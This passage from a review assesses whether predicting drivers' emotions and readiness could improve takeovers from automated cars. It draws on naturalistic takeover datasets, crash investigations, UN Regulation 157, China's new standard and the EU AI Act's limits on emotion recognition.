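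A fair ranking would require testing the models on the same set of takeovers and the same unseen drivers, with one definition of success and the same data cut-off at the takeover request. The drivers would also need to be in different moods. None of these experiments made people angry, sad or cheerful, so the scores don't show how well the models would work for a furious driver with hands on the wheel and eyes on the road.

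### A 90 percent detector and a rare state

"Not ready" was common in Driver-Net's clips because the researchers had arranged for people to be distracted, but it might be rare in ordinary use. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 90 percent of drivers who are ready and 90 percent of those who are not, and it judges 1,000 drivers at the moment of a takeover request. The table compares Driver-Net's mix, which would include 596 unready drivers, with a mix that includes only 20.

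| | 596 not ready | 20 not ready |
|---|---|---|
| Caught | 536 | 18 |
| Missed | 60 | 2 |
| False alarms | 40 | 98 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 93% | 16% |

The same detector is 90 percent accurate in both columns, but when the state is rare, five out of six of its warnings go to drivers who were ready.

A detector with 90 percent accuracy might not catch those 18 drivers. If it missed all 20 unready drivers and raised 80 false alarms, it would still be right 900 times out of 1,000.

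A car that checks the driver's readiness continuously, rather than only at a takeover request, will produce many more false alarms. At one check every ten seconds, or 360 an hour, a detector that misjudges a ready driver one time in ten would give about 36 false alarms an hour. These would probably cluster, for example when low sun or glasses interfered with the camera, and some drivers would get far more than others. To average one false alarm an hour, the detector would have to judge a ready driver correctly in 359 of 360 checks, or 99.7 percent.

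## Takeovers recorded on public roads

Recordings from ordinary cars capture takeovers in everyday driving, whereas in a laboratory researchers decide how often drivers are distracted and which hazard they will meet. Drivers on the road could be hurt, so they have a real reason to be careful, and they may have used the automation long enough to become bored with it or to trust it too much.

Road recordings have their own weaknesses. Researchers do not induce emotions in the drivers, emergencies are rare, and most of the cars have Level 2 automation. Drivers also start most takeovers themselves. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024) notes that driver-initiated takeovers are more common in the real world, but that most studies test responses to a takeover request.

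Many of these takeovers are routine. Yang, McKerral and colleagues classified 739 takeovers made by eight Cadillac drivers and eight Tesla drivers. Drivers who braked at normal highway speed were often approaching an exit or slower traffic. Evasive manoeuvres tended to happen in slow traffic, after the Cadillac's system braked hard or the Tesla's steered sharply.

### Readiness in the eyes of observers

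For *Looking at the Driver/Rider in Autonomous Vehicles to Predict Take-Over Readiness*, Deo and Trivedi (2018) filmed 11 people in a Tesla on California freeways while the car steered and controlled its speed. Deo and Trivedi call the car conditionally autonomous, but Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system. Four cameras covered the driver's face, hands, body and feet. Other sensors measured how far the hands were from the wheel and the feet from the pedals.

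Five observers familiar with Autopilot watched 30-second clips and rated the driver's readiness from 1 to 5 for every two seconds of video. The 260 clips totaled 2 hours and 10 minutes. One observer rarely gave more than a 3, while another gave mostly 3 to 5, so the researchers converted the ratings to a common scale before averaging them. The average of five observers then had a reliability of 0.87, where 1 is perfect. Most clips had only two observers, whose average had a reliability of 0.77.

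The model first used image-recognition networks to identify the driver's gaze direction, hand activity and posture. An LSTM then combined two seconds of this information and gave more weight to revealing moments, such as a quick glance at a phone. Its ratings differed from the observers' by 0.449 points on average.

| Input | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| Feet | 1.00 |
| Posture | 0.82 |
| Gaze | 0.58 |
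| Hands | 0.57 |
| Gaze and hands | 0.46 |
| Everything | 0.45 |

Giving every driver the same rating would probably produce about the same error as the feet-only model, so the full model roughly halves that error. Three of the six test drivers also appeared in the data used to develop the model, which may have lowered its error.

Observers tended to give low ratings to drivers holding a phone or tablet, which is consistent with the delays that handheld devices cause in simulators. But the observers presumably already believed that phones distract people, and their ratings were not tested as predictors of how drivers would take over.

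The same laboratory, at the University of California San Diego, then studied actual takeovers. In *Autonomous Vehicles that Alert Humans to Take-Over Controls*, Rangesh, Deo and colleagues (2021) told people to take over from a real automated car and modelled how long they needed to get their eyes, hands and feet ready. According to a follow-up by Greer, Deo and colleagues, *Safe Control Transitions*, these takeovers happened on a test track in Iowa. More than 100 people did activities such as texting or counting coins while a Tesla held its lane at 30 mph. Autopilot switched off at the moment of the takeover request.

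The team did not repeat this in freeway traffic because it would have been unsafe. Instead, three drivers on the freeway responded to 295 takeover requests by looking up and putting their hands on the wheel while the car kept control.

On the track, distracted drivers changed speed more after the request than attentive ones, and drivers who had closed their eyes drifted farthest from the centre of the lane. But for individual takeovers, the readiness rating and the takeover time were at most weakly correlated with these measures, and Greer and colleagues call the link inconclusive. Some drivers stopped the car, which counted as a large change in speed though it was harmless on an empty track. Still, a model that reproduces observers' ratings well, as Driver-Net does in the laboratory, may not predict how well someone will drive.

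### Three large collections from 2026

Researchers at the University of South Florida have since assembled far larger collections. The recordings come from a device made by comma.ai that owners mount on the windscreen. It runs openpilot, open-source software that can steer the car and control its speed, or just record while the car's own system drives. Much of the data comes from enthusiasts who volunteered their recordings, so these drivers probably know more about automation than most people.

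*ADAS-TO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), published in March, presents the first collection. (This Wang is not the one who led ViE-Take.) *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026), published in November, enlarges and analyses that collection. *BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection that does not reuse ADAS-TO's data.

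| | ADAS-TO, March | ADAS-TO, November | BATON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 327 | 364 | 173 |
| Length | 87 hours | About 91 hours | 204.9 hours |
| Takeovers | 15,659 | 16,446 | 1,793 in the part used for testing |
| Sensors | Road camera, radar, car's signals | Road camera, radar, car's signals | The same, plus cabin camera and location |
| Driver's face | No | No | Yes |
| Emotion label | No | No | No |

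ADAS-TO counts a takeover whenever the automation switches off and stays off for at least a second. Each clip covers the ten seconds before and after the takeover. The driver braked first in 39.6 percent of the March clips, steered first in 25.3 percent and accelerated first in 13.5 percent. In 13.7 percent the system switched off with no recorded driver input, and in the rest the driver used several controls at once.

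Few of these takeovers were close calls. The car was typically 16 centimetres from the centre of its lane. When it was closing on a vehicle ahead, the median time to collision was 14.9 seconds. Only 285 clips, or 1.8 percent, met the researchers' definition of critical, which was a time to collision under 3 seconds or a gap the car would cover in under 0.8 seconds.

Wang, Xu and colleagues then gave a vision-language model, an AI model that interprets images and text, three frames from the five seconds before each critical takeover, along with sensor readings. In 59.3 percent of the clips, it found a useful visual cue at least three seconds before the driver acted, such as a red light or the brake lights of the car ahead. This suggests that a car could warn drivers earlier. But the model was tested only on clips that ended in a critical takeover, and brake lights are common in ordinary traffic.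 Without the same test on uneventful clips, we can't know how many false alarms such a warning would cause.

### After the driver acts

For the November analysis, reviewers sorted the 16,446 takeovers by what the driver did next. In 60 percent, the driver was turning, changing lanes or stopping for something like a red light. Wang and Zhou excluded these and analysed 6,206 takeovers in which the car kept to its lane or followed another vehicle. The sorting involved judgement, and a blind recheck of 325 clips gave the same label only 79.4 percent of the time.

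In 65.6 percent of the cases where drivers braked or steered, they started before the automation switched off, typically by less than a tenth of a second. Pressing the brake often switches the automation off, so the switch-off time cannot be treated as the time of a takeover request. These data therefore give no takeover time comparable with the simulator's.

In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5 percent of these, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off.

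A short calculation shows why braking does not help at once. While the car is closing on the vehicle ahead,

change in time to collision per second = −1 + (gap × extra braking) ÷ closing speed²

where the extra braking is how much harder the car brakes than the vehicle ahead. With a 30-metre gap and a closing speed of 5 m/s, the time to collision is six seconds. It keeps falling until the extra braking exceeds 5² ÷ 30 = 0.83 m/s². A driver who has only begun to press the pedal is still losing time.

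The 78.5 percent figure is partly due to how Wang and Zhou chose the cases, because a car already closing on another will usually get closer for a moment whoever is driving. Among all takeovers with valid measurements before and after, the figure was 62.5 percent. The recordings show that danger can grow after a prompt response, but not what would have happened if the automation had stayed on.

The researchers also fitted a formula for how hard drivers brake:

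braking = 3.21 × speed^0.74 × gap^−0.22 × (closing speed ÷ gap)

The last term is called looming because it describes how quickly the vehicle ahead grows in the driver's view. In the example above, a driver travelling at 20 m/s would brake at about 2.3 m/s², enough to make the time to collision rise. The full model adds short delays for the driver and the car. For drivers whose data were not used to fit it, the model predicted the gap over five seconds with a median error of 1.34 metres when given the movement of the vehicle ahead. The error was 1.84 metres when the model also predicted that movement.

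Wang and Zhou compared the automated car's approach with what this average driver would have done. People were more likely to take over when the car let looming grow more than the model driver would have. Each extra 0.01 per second of looming raised the odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second by about 20 percent. This is a plausible explanation of why people take over, but including it improved prediction only slightly, raising the AUC from 0.756 to 0.765.

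### Forecasting a takeover before it starts

Of the three collections, only BATON includes video of the driver. It also includes the output of openpilot's driver monitoring, which estimates the driver's attention and the state of their eyes. In its main takeover test, a model uses five seconds of data to predict whether the driver will take over within the next three seconds.

Wang, Li and colleagues run this test in two versions. In the detection version, the model receives the driver's use of the pedals and steering wheel, so it may be recognising a takeover that has already begun. The anticipation version removes those signals and uses only data recorded at least one second before the driver acts.

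The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises a model's precision as it identifies more of the takeovers. Random guessing gives a score about equal to the share of examples that precede a takeover.

| | Detection | Anticipation |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.120 | 0.035 |
| Logged signals | 0.479 | 0.056 |
| Logged signals and driver's posture | 0.514 | 0.070 |

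The best detection score is more than four times that of guessing, while the best anticipation score is only twice that of guessing. At a threshold that allows one false alarm per hour, the best detection model catches 28 percent of takeovers and the anticipation models catch at most 2 percent. The anticipation test includes only 92 takeovers, from 20 drivers, but a second group with 160 takeovers gave much the same result. Extending the data to 30 or 60 seconds did not improve the results.

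BATON's result is relevant to the laboratory models because several of them may have used data from after the driver began to respond. It shows how much of a high score can come from data on the driver's own actions. The laboratory models' scores might not fall as sharply, though, because they predict how quickly or how well someone responds to a request, whereas BATON's models predict whether someone will take over at all.

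BATON's poor anticipation scores seem to conflict with the early cues in ADAS-TO. One reason may be that drivers often see brake lights ahead but rarely take over in response. ADAS-TO's figure also covers only critical cases, while BATON includes planned takeovers. A driver who intends to leave at the next exit may give no sign of it until the last moment. Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that the signals lack the necessary information, and suggest recording gaze or bodily signals in more detail.

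### Why these recordings cannot settle the question of emotion

ADAS-TO's video doesn't show the driver, so it can't be labeled for emotion. BATON's video does show the driver, and observers could in principle label the raw footage, which the researchers release only after strict screening. The labels would have the usual problems of reading emotion from a face.

BATON might also contain very few emotional drivers to label. In the Dingus crash study, drivers were visibly emotional in 0.22 percent of ordinary clips. At that rate, about four of BATON's 1,793 takeovers would involve a visibly emotional driver. Takeovers may well provoke more emotion than ordinary driving, but even 40 cases would be too few to compare anger, sadness and fear, particularly as the situation that upset the driver might also have made the takeover harder.

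### Road and simulator compared

For the few measures that exist in both settings, the table compares the range of averages in Du's film experiment with medians from the more dangerous takeovers on the road.

| Measure | Simulator | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to collision | 0.67–0.98 s | 2.5 s |
| Maximum acceleration or braking | 3.95–6.56 m/s² | 3.3 m/s² |
| Jerk | 42–115 m/s³ | 6.7 m/s³ |

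The first two road figures come from takeovers that Wang and Zhou chose because the car was rapidly closing on another vehicle. The jerk figure comes from critical traffic situations in the March version of ADAS-TO.

Du's experiment gave every driver four seconds to avoid a hazard, so it was harsher than even these selected cases. In the November analysis, the median minimum time to collision was 8.7 seconds across all takeovers in which the car was closing on another vehicle. Simulator results may therefore describe rare emergencies reasonably well but everyday takeovers poorly. Eriksson and Stanton's study of non-urgent takeovers, which Wang and Zhou cite, may be a better guide to everyday driving. Takeover times in that study ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

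The difference in jerk is too large for urgency alone to explain. Du's figure combines braking with sideways movement, while the road figure covers only braking and acceleration. Most ADAS-TO clips also contain ten measurements per second, which can miss brief peaks. But part of the difference probably comes from Du's stationary simulator, which lacked the feel of a real car.

Road and simulator results are more consistent on what makes a takeover rough. On the road, drivers braked harder when they were closing faster (a correlation of 0.61) and when they had less time before a collision (−0.50). Gold's drivers also handled the car more roughly with less warning, and in Azimi's experiment the hazard had the largest effect. Results from both settings also suggest that takeover time is a poor guide to takeover quality, although the real-car evidence comes from the Iowa test track.

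### Drivers who never took over

Collections of takeovers leave out drivers who never took over, but crash investigations cover some of them. The most detailed recent investigations are by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents. Its *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* covers two crashes in early 2024 involving Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel.

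In San Antonio, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a Honda that had stopped on the motorway, killing the Honda's driver. Another motorist had just changed lanes to avoid the stopped car. According to the NTSB, data from the Ford showed that its driver had been using BlueCruise. A week later in Philadelphia, another Mach-E hit two stationary cars in a motorway work zone, killing their drivers.

According to findings reported by Collision Repair Mag, neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact. Both cars had driver monitoring systems meant to detect distraction, but investigators found that these missed glances away from the road, according to KVIA (2026).

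The NTSB concluded that overreliance on the automation contributed to both crashes. In the Philadelphia crash, it also blamed the driver's impairment from alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and distraction, probably by a phone. The driver was going about 27 mph over the speed limit, a speed Ford's system allowed.

A newer NHTSA investigation concerns openpilot, the software behind ADAS-TO and BATON. It follows five crashes into stopped vehicles that killed three people and injured 11, as Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*. Opening an investigation does not establish that the software or its driver monitoring was at fault.

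The BlueCruise crashes show that a Level 2 driver can fail to respond at all, even in a car that monitors attention. They are weaker evidence about Level 3, where the car has to request a takeover. A request might have alerted a driver looking at a phone, but it might not have helped a drunk one. The car would also have had to detect the hazard to issue one, and neither Ford braked for the vehicles in its path.

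The crashes provide even less information about emotion. The Philadelphia finding contains no mention of it. A vehicle log can record whether a driver braked, but not whether the driver was angry, upset or calm.

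## What rules and cars require, and how a prediction could be used

A Level 3 car relies on the driver to take over when needed, but the driver may be watching a film, so regulators require the car to check that the driver can respond. These checks cover whether the driver is in the seat and belted, as well as the driver's eyes and movements. A carmaker that wanted to add a check of the driver's emotion would have to comply with these rules and with European limits on software that infers feelings.

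### UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving a car that keeps its own lane and speed without supervision. It took effect in January 2021, and UN treaty records list 57 parties. It covers only roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. An amendment in force since January 2023 raised its speed limit from 60 km/h to 130 km/h.

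The car must first check that the driver is there. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt, the car has to issue a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand.

The car must also check that the driver is available to drive. It must confirm this through at least two separate signs, each within the last 30 seconds. The regulation's examples are blinking, eye closure, a deliberate movement of the head or body, and the use of a control that only the driver operates. If the car cannot confirm two signs, it must warn the driver immediately and, if the warning continues for 15 seconds, request a takeover.

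The table applies the slowest permitted timing to a driver who falls asleep.

| Time since the last signs of availability | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 30 s | Starts a warning |
| 45 s | Requests a takeover |
| 49 s | Makes the request more insistent and adds a physical signal, such as vibration |
| 55 s | May begin to stop |

At 130 km/h, the car would travel about two kilometres in those 55 seconds. It would still be driving itself, which makes the delay less alarming, and a manufacturer may design the system to react sooner.

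The car must keep driving during the takeover request, though it may slow down. Any film on a built-in screen must stop as soon as the request begins, which should help a driver who is absorbed in it, but a film on the driver's own phone would keep playing. If the driver does not respond, the car must wait at least ten seconds before it can begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre", unless a severe fault occurs, in which case it can begin immediately. The car switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s². If it can change lanes by itself, it should look for a safer place to stop, such as the hard shoulder. Otherwise it stops in its lane.

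If a driver responds to a takeover request just by taking hold of the wheel, the car hands over control only after confirming that the driver is attentive, for example that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. A driver holding the wheel can also take control by steering, braking or accelerating.

None of the listed criteria is an emotion, so a furious driver who is belted in, blinking and facing the road passes every test. But the listed signs are only examples, and the car may classify a driver as unavailable at any time. A manufacturer could therefore try to add a measure of emotion, but would have to justify its criteria with evidence when applying for approval.

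Many simulator takeovers also look unusually harsh by the regulation's standard. An approved car must avoid any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision, even after it has requested a takeover. In Du's film experiment, the roadworks were about 63 metres away when the request came. Braking at 5 m/s² from its speed in the experiment, the car would have stopped in about 25 metres. The regulation would not have covered that road, but a car built to the same standard should have been able to stop without the driver's help. A slow response from the driver matters less in such a car, but a rough one could still be dangerous because the driver can override the automation and swerve.

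A newer UN regulation, No. 185, covers automated driving more broadly. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) lists a proposal to exempt lane-keeping systems from approval under Regulation 157 if they are approved under Regulation 185.

### China's standard

China issued its first compulsory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 cars, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and replaces a voluntary standard from 2024. According to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, the automation must be at least as safe as a competent, attentive human driver, and a Level 3 car must monitor whether the driver is ready to take back control.

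"Readiness" could cover more than the UN's "availability", because someone can be awake and facing forwards without being fit to drive. But the published summaries don't mention emotion. LexisNexis' *MIIT Seeks Comments on Intelligent and Connected Vehicle* lists changes to the monitoring requirements among the draft's revisions but does not explain them.

The rules for China's Level 3 trials show more concretely what monitoring has meant so far. Drivers may look away from the road, but they may not close their eyes for long, leave the seat or undo the belt (Huanqiu, 2025). If the car detects any of these violations, it requests a takeover. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must be able to stop safely. Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026) describes a draft that would have the car move out of the way of traffic before stopping.

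### Europe's rules on emotion recognition

Article 5 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, unless the system is intended for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025.

The ban applies to workplaces, so it does not stop carmakers from offering emotion detectors to private motorists. A lorry cab or a taxi is a workplace for the person employed to drive it, so a detector there would need the safety exception. That exception would probably cover software that made takeover requests more insistent for an angry taxi driver, but not an employer's use of the same software to judge how cheerful drivers were with passengers. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 interpret the exception narrowly, as protecting life and health but not, for example, property.

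Fatigue falls outside these rules because the Act's introductory text treats it as a physical state. The text excludes systems that detect tired professional drivers, for example, from the definition of emotion recognition. Stress is harder to classify because Liu's stress detector used physical signals, pulse and sweat, but a company might use it to infer that a driver was anxious.

The Act can also cover a model that doesn't predict emotions, because the definition includes systems that use biometric data to infer "emotions or intentions". DeepTake might count, since it predicts whether a driver intends to respond to a takeover request, partly from eye movements and pulse. However, the workplace ban itself refers only to emotions.

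Where emotion recognition is legal, the Act generally classes it as high-risk, which brings duties such as testing and documentation. Those duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027. Cars are a partial exception because, for AI that serves as a safety component, the Act leaves most of the detailed requirements to the EU's vehicle-approval laws. A carmaker's duties could therefore depend on whether its detector helps to control the handover or only chooses music.

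### Who is selling Level 3

Few private drivers can buy a Level 3 car at the end of 2026. Mercedes and BMW are dropping Level 3 for now while their driver-assistance systems take on more tasks, according to Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, a German trade report from November.

S&P Global's *OEMs are pausing their Level 3 autonomous driving ambitions* (2026) explains why buyers were unimpressed. The equipment cost €6,000 to €7,000 and worked only in good weather on approved German motorways, at up to 60 km/h until the limit was raised recently. It also switched itself off regularly. BMW's development chief, Joachim Post, said in March that demand was too low to make Level 3 profitable.

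General Motors plans to sell a car that lets drivers look away on motorways, starting with the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ. Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* that GM's product chief, Sterling Anderson, rejects the Level 3 label. Anderson distinguishes systems that need a ready human from those that do not, and says GM intends to skip the first kind. If GM succeeds, its drivers should never face an emergency takeover. They may still have to make planned takeovers, since drivers would need to handle the exits, according to reports from 2025.

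In China, by contrast, Volkswagen plans to put Level 3 in customers' cars in the second half of 2027, just after the new standard takes effect, using software it is developing with the Chinese company Horizon Robotics, according to Carscoops' *Volkswagen's Level 3 Debuts On Two Cars The West Will Never See*. *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* (蔺, 2026) reports that one Chinese researcher, Ji Xuehong, expects Level 3 to reach large scale by 2027. That would be a large increase from the trials that Huanqiu described in December 2025, in which one model could drive itself at up to 80 km/h on certain roads in Beijing and another at up to 50 km/h in Chongqing traffic jams. Neither was on sale to the public.

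For the next few years, most drivers who take over from automation will therefore be using Level 2, where they often have to act without a takeover request. A prediction could still trigger a reminder to pay attention, but when there is no request, there is no time budget to extend.

### Giving the driver more time

If a car predicted a slow or clumsy takeover, it could request the takeover earlier. Liang (2026), in *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, argues for adjusting the time budget to the driver and the situation. Mercedes gave drivers ten seconds to take over and many simulator studies use seven, but people vary too much for one time budget to suit everyone. Even in road tests by four companies in California, takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

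Liang limits the proposal to planned takeovers with low urgency, such as the end of a motorway section where the automation works. These are predictable well in advance. When something falls off a lorry, the car can only request a takeover once it has detected the hazard, however upset the driver is.

But Regulation 157 already guarantees a fairly long budget for planned takeovers. The car must make the request early enough that, if nobody responds, it will have stopped before the planned point. At 130 km/h (36.1 m/s), with ten seconds of waiting and then braking at 4 m/s², the shortest distance is

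36.1 × 10 + 36.1² ÷ (2 × 4) ≈ 524 metres

A car holding its speed would cover that distance in 14.5 seconds, close to the top of the 5-to-15-second range that the experimental studies in Liang's earlier review recommended. Giving an angry driver a few more seconds would probably help little. A takeover request that comes much too early can also seem like a false alarm.

In an unplanned takeover, the car can sometimes give the driver more time by slowing down. Suppose it detects a closed lane 300 metres ahead at 130 km/h. It would reach the closure in 8.3 seconds at constant speed, or in 13.0 seconds if it braked gently at 2 m/s². This would help a calm driver as much as an angry one, so the car does not need to predict the driver's emotion. The main risk is to traffic behind.

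The evidence gives only modest support for adapting the time budget to the driver's emotion, and no experiment covered here has tested this. In Pan's study, angry taxi drivers responded late, so an earlier request might have helped them. In Sanghavi's, angry drivers responded as quickly as neutral ones but then drove too fast, which an earlier request might not have prevented.

Shortening the time budget for drivers the car classified as ready would be dangerous, because any driver it misclassified would have less time than under a fixed rule. An adaptive system should therefore only add time to a budget that is already safe.

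### Making the warning more urgent

A more urgent sound is easier to provide than more time and is supported by better evidence. Drivers took over faster after more insistent signals in both Sanghavi's experiment and the 2023 study of assertive requests. The 2023 study also tested whether an insistent alarm might stress drivers and make them drive worse. Apart from harder braking, it found no such effect, either immediately after the takeover or later.

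Finding no difference is reassuring, but it does not show that there is none. The harder braking matters on a busy motorway, where it could surprise the driver behind. The study also did not put people into an emotional state first, so an insistent alarm could still be worse for someone who is already anxious.

Regulation 157 already requires the car to escalate its takeover request within four seconds, so a prediction could only make the escalation happen sooner. Many drivers would respond before the escalation anyway, and starting with the stronger signal might save them a little time. Drivers who are slow to respond would gain more.

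If an urgent signal helps most people and does little harm, the simplest policy is to use it for everyone when the hazard is urgent. Predicting emotion would be worthwhile only if some drivers did better with a gentler signal, and the evidence for that is missing.

### Talking to the driver

An in-car voice could try to calm an angry driver, or it could describe the traffic. Zieger and colleagues' experiment with two small robots as in-car assistants is sometimes relevant to this choice but did not test it directly. The researchers varied the robots' accuracy, not how soothing they sounded. One robot was always right, while the other gave three pieces of information about each event, one of which was wrong.

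With the unreliable robot, happy students drove more jerkily than they did with the reliable one, and more jerkily than angry students did. One explanation is that happy students relied more on what they were told. They had noticed less of the road for themselves, so a wrong detail could have left them unprepared. But jerk was one of many takeover measures, and the other results did not show this pattern. Neither emotion nor accuracy significantly changed how often students followed the robots' suggestions to take over.

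Angry students seemed less attached to the assistants. They gave an average rating of 1.29 when asked whether they would feel a sense of loss without them, compared with 2.47 for happy students and 2.40 for neutral ones. Angry people may therefore be the least receptive to an assistant meant to calm them.

Zieger and colleagues summarise earlier experiments on how a voice assistant should speak to drivers. In one, Jeon's team (2015) compared two ways of speaking to angry drivers. One drew their attention outwards, with lines such as "If you see any restaurant, let me know." The other gave orders, such as "Forget your angry feelings. You are driving now." The first improved the drivers' awareness and performance, and they liked it better. This suggests that a car can help an angry driver without mentioning anger. Such prompts would also be less awkward, and do little harm, if the car mistook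 a calm driver for an angry one.

The tone of the car's voice may need to depend on whether the person or the car is driving. Yoo's team (2022) found that a dominant voice improved awareness in manual driving, but a submissive one worked better in Level 3. Drivers who heard the submissive voice also trusted the car more and controlled their anger better. Koo's team (2015) tested different messages from the car and found that explaining both what it was doing and why led to the safest driving but also the most anxiety. Explaining only why produced less anxiety and more trust.

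Any such conversation would have to take place before the takeover request, because a three-second sentence uses nearly a third of the ten seconds before an approved car may begin to stop. There is plenty of time to talk during a long automated stretch, and a driver who has been talking about the traffic may already know what is in the next lane.

### Refusing to hand over

The most drastic use of a prediction would be to withhold control from a driver predicted to be unfit, and then stop the car. Approved Level 3 cars must already be able to stop when the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request. Withholding control makes good sense when the driver is asleep or unconscious.

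Refusing to hand control to a driver because they are angry is much harder to justify. Regulation 157 requires that the driver can always override the system. The car may weaken or suppress a driver's input when it detects that the input would cause an imminent collision, but this exception depends on the driver's actions, not their emotions. A general refusal based on anger would therefore conflict with the right to override. A refusal that drivers could override would not stop some of those most likely to cause trouble, such as Pan's angry taxi drivers, who were more likely to switch the automation off when they did not have to.

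Stopping is dangerous too. The people who died in the two BlueCruise crashes were in vehicles that had stopped on a motorway. Stopping automatically with hazard lights on is safer than sitting unlit in a traffic lane, especially if the car can reach the hard shoulder. It still exposes the occupants to risks that an irritable but competent driver would have avoided.

No experiment covered here has compared refusing an emotional driver control with letting the driver take over. The taxi drivers' poorer lane-keeping and the students' rougher braking do not show that stopping the car would have been safer.

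### What mistakes would cost

These uses can tolerate very different error rates. A car should act on a prediction only if

correct detections × benefit of each > false alarms × harm of each

In the earlier calculation, where the detector was 90 percent accurate and the state was rare, about five in six warnings went to drivers who were ready. For the warnings to do more good than harm overall, each correct detection would have to do more than five times as much good as a false alarm does harm. A slightly more urgent tone might meet that condition, but stopping the car on the motorway would not unless the emotion was extremely dangerous.

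The left side of this sum is even smaller for emotion, because an angry driver will probably take over adequately, perhaps with more speed than is wise, whereas a sleeping driver almost certainly cannot take over. Even a perfect anger detector would therefore often prompt an unnecessary action.

Unnecessary early takeover requests would add to the interruptions from regular deactivation, which S&P Global says disappointed buyers of Level 3 cars. A driver who is wrongly told to calm down may become annoyed, which is the kind of state the system was meant to correct. These mistakes would most affect people whose faces the software reads badly.

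The privacy risk depends on what the car keeps. Emotion readings that the car uses for a few seconds and then deletes reveal little, but a stored record that the driver was angry just before a crash could interest an insurer, an employer or a court. In September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion that courts may require manufacturers to hand over automated-driving records needed to establish the cause of a crash, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial list of laws and standards. EU law requires drowsiness and distraction warning systems to process data inside the car and delete it straight afterwards. An emotion detector could follow the same rule, but deleting the data would make it harder for investigators to check why the car had acted as it did.

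If a car classed its driver as unfit and handed over control anyway, a victim's lawyer could also use the record against the manufacturer. Under a draft revision of China's traffic law published in August 2026, the manufacturer would be responsible for traffic violations committed while the automation was active. That would give the company some reason to return control promptly, even to a driver who may be unfit.

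### Handovers that work in any state

The alternative to detecting emotion is to design a handover that a sad, furious or bored driver can manage as well as anyone else. The car would stop any film the driver was watching, give an unmistakable signal, slow down where safe, and keep avoiding obstacles until the driver had clearly taken control. If nobody responded, it would stop in a sensible place. Regulation 157 already requires or allows most of this, and GM says it plans to go further by trying to remove the need for a ready driver.

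A fixed design has several advantages. The car can respond to the stronger influences on takeover time, such as a phone in the driver's hand, without estimating the driver's emotion. The design also protects drivers whose emotion a camera would miss, probably the majority, judging by the neutral faces in van Elburg's simulator. And it works on the first day, before the car has any data on how its owner normally looks.

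Supporters of adaptation can reply that a single design has to suit the slowest and least steady drivers, so it suits everyone else less well. If every takeover request is very early and loud, alert drivers may stop taking requests seriously. Supporters can also point out that some effects of emotion appear only once the driver has control. A well-designed handover may return control safely to an angry driver, but that driver can still speed and refuse to give way.

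The first part of this reply supports adapting to the driver, but not necessarily to the driver's emotion. A car can detect that someone is holding a phone or has not looked up for ten minutes, and both are easier to detect than sadness and more closely tied to the delay. The car can also measure its own speed. A reminder based on the speedometer would reach every driver who was going too fast after a takeover, whether from anger or habit, and would not interrupt angry drivers who were driving well.

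Emotion therefore has a fairly small role at present, mainly in choosing harmless measures such as a prompt about the surroundings. A larger role would be justified if adapting to emotion improved on a good fixed handover. Researchers could test this by giving angry, stressed and calm drivers the same well-designed handover, letting the car adapt to emotion for half of each group, and counting the errors in the minute after drivers took control. If a car that tracked only eyes and hands did equally well, the emotion detector would introduce mistakes and reduce privacy without improving the handover.
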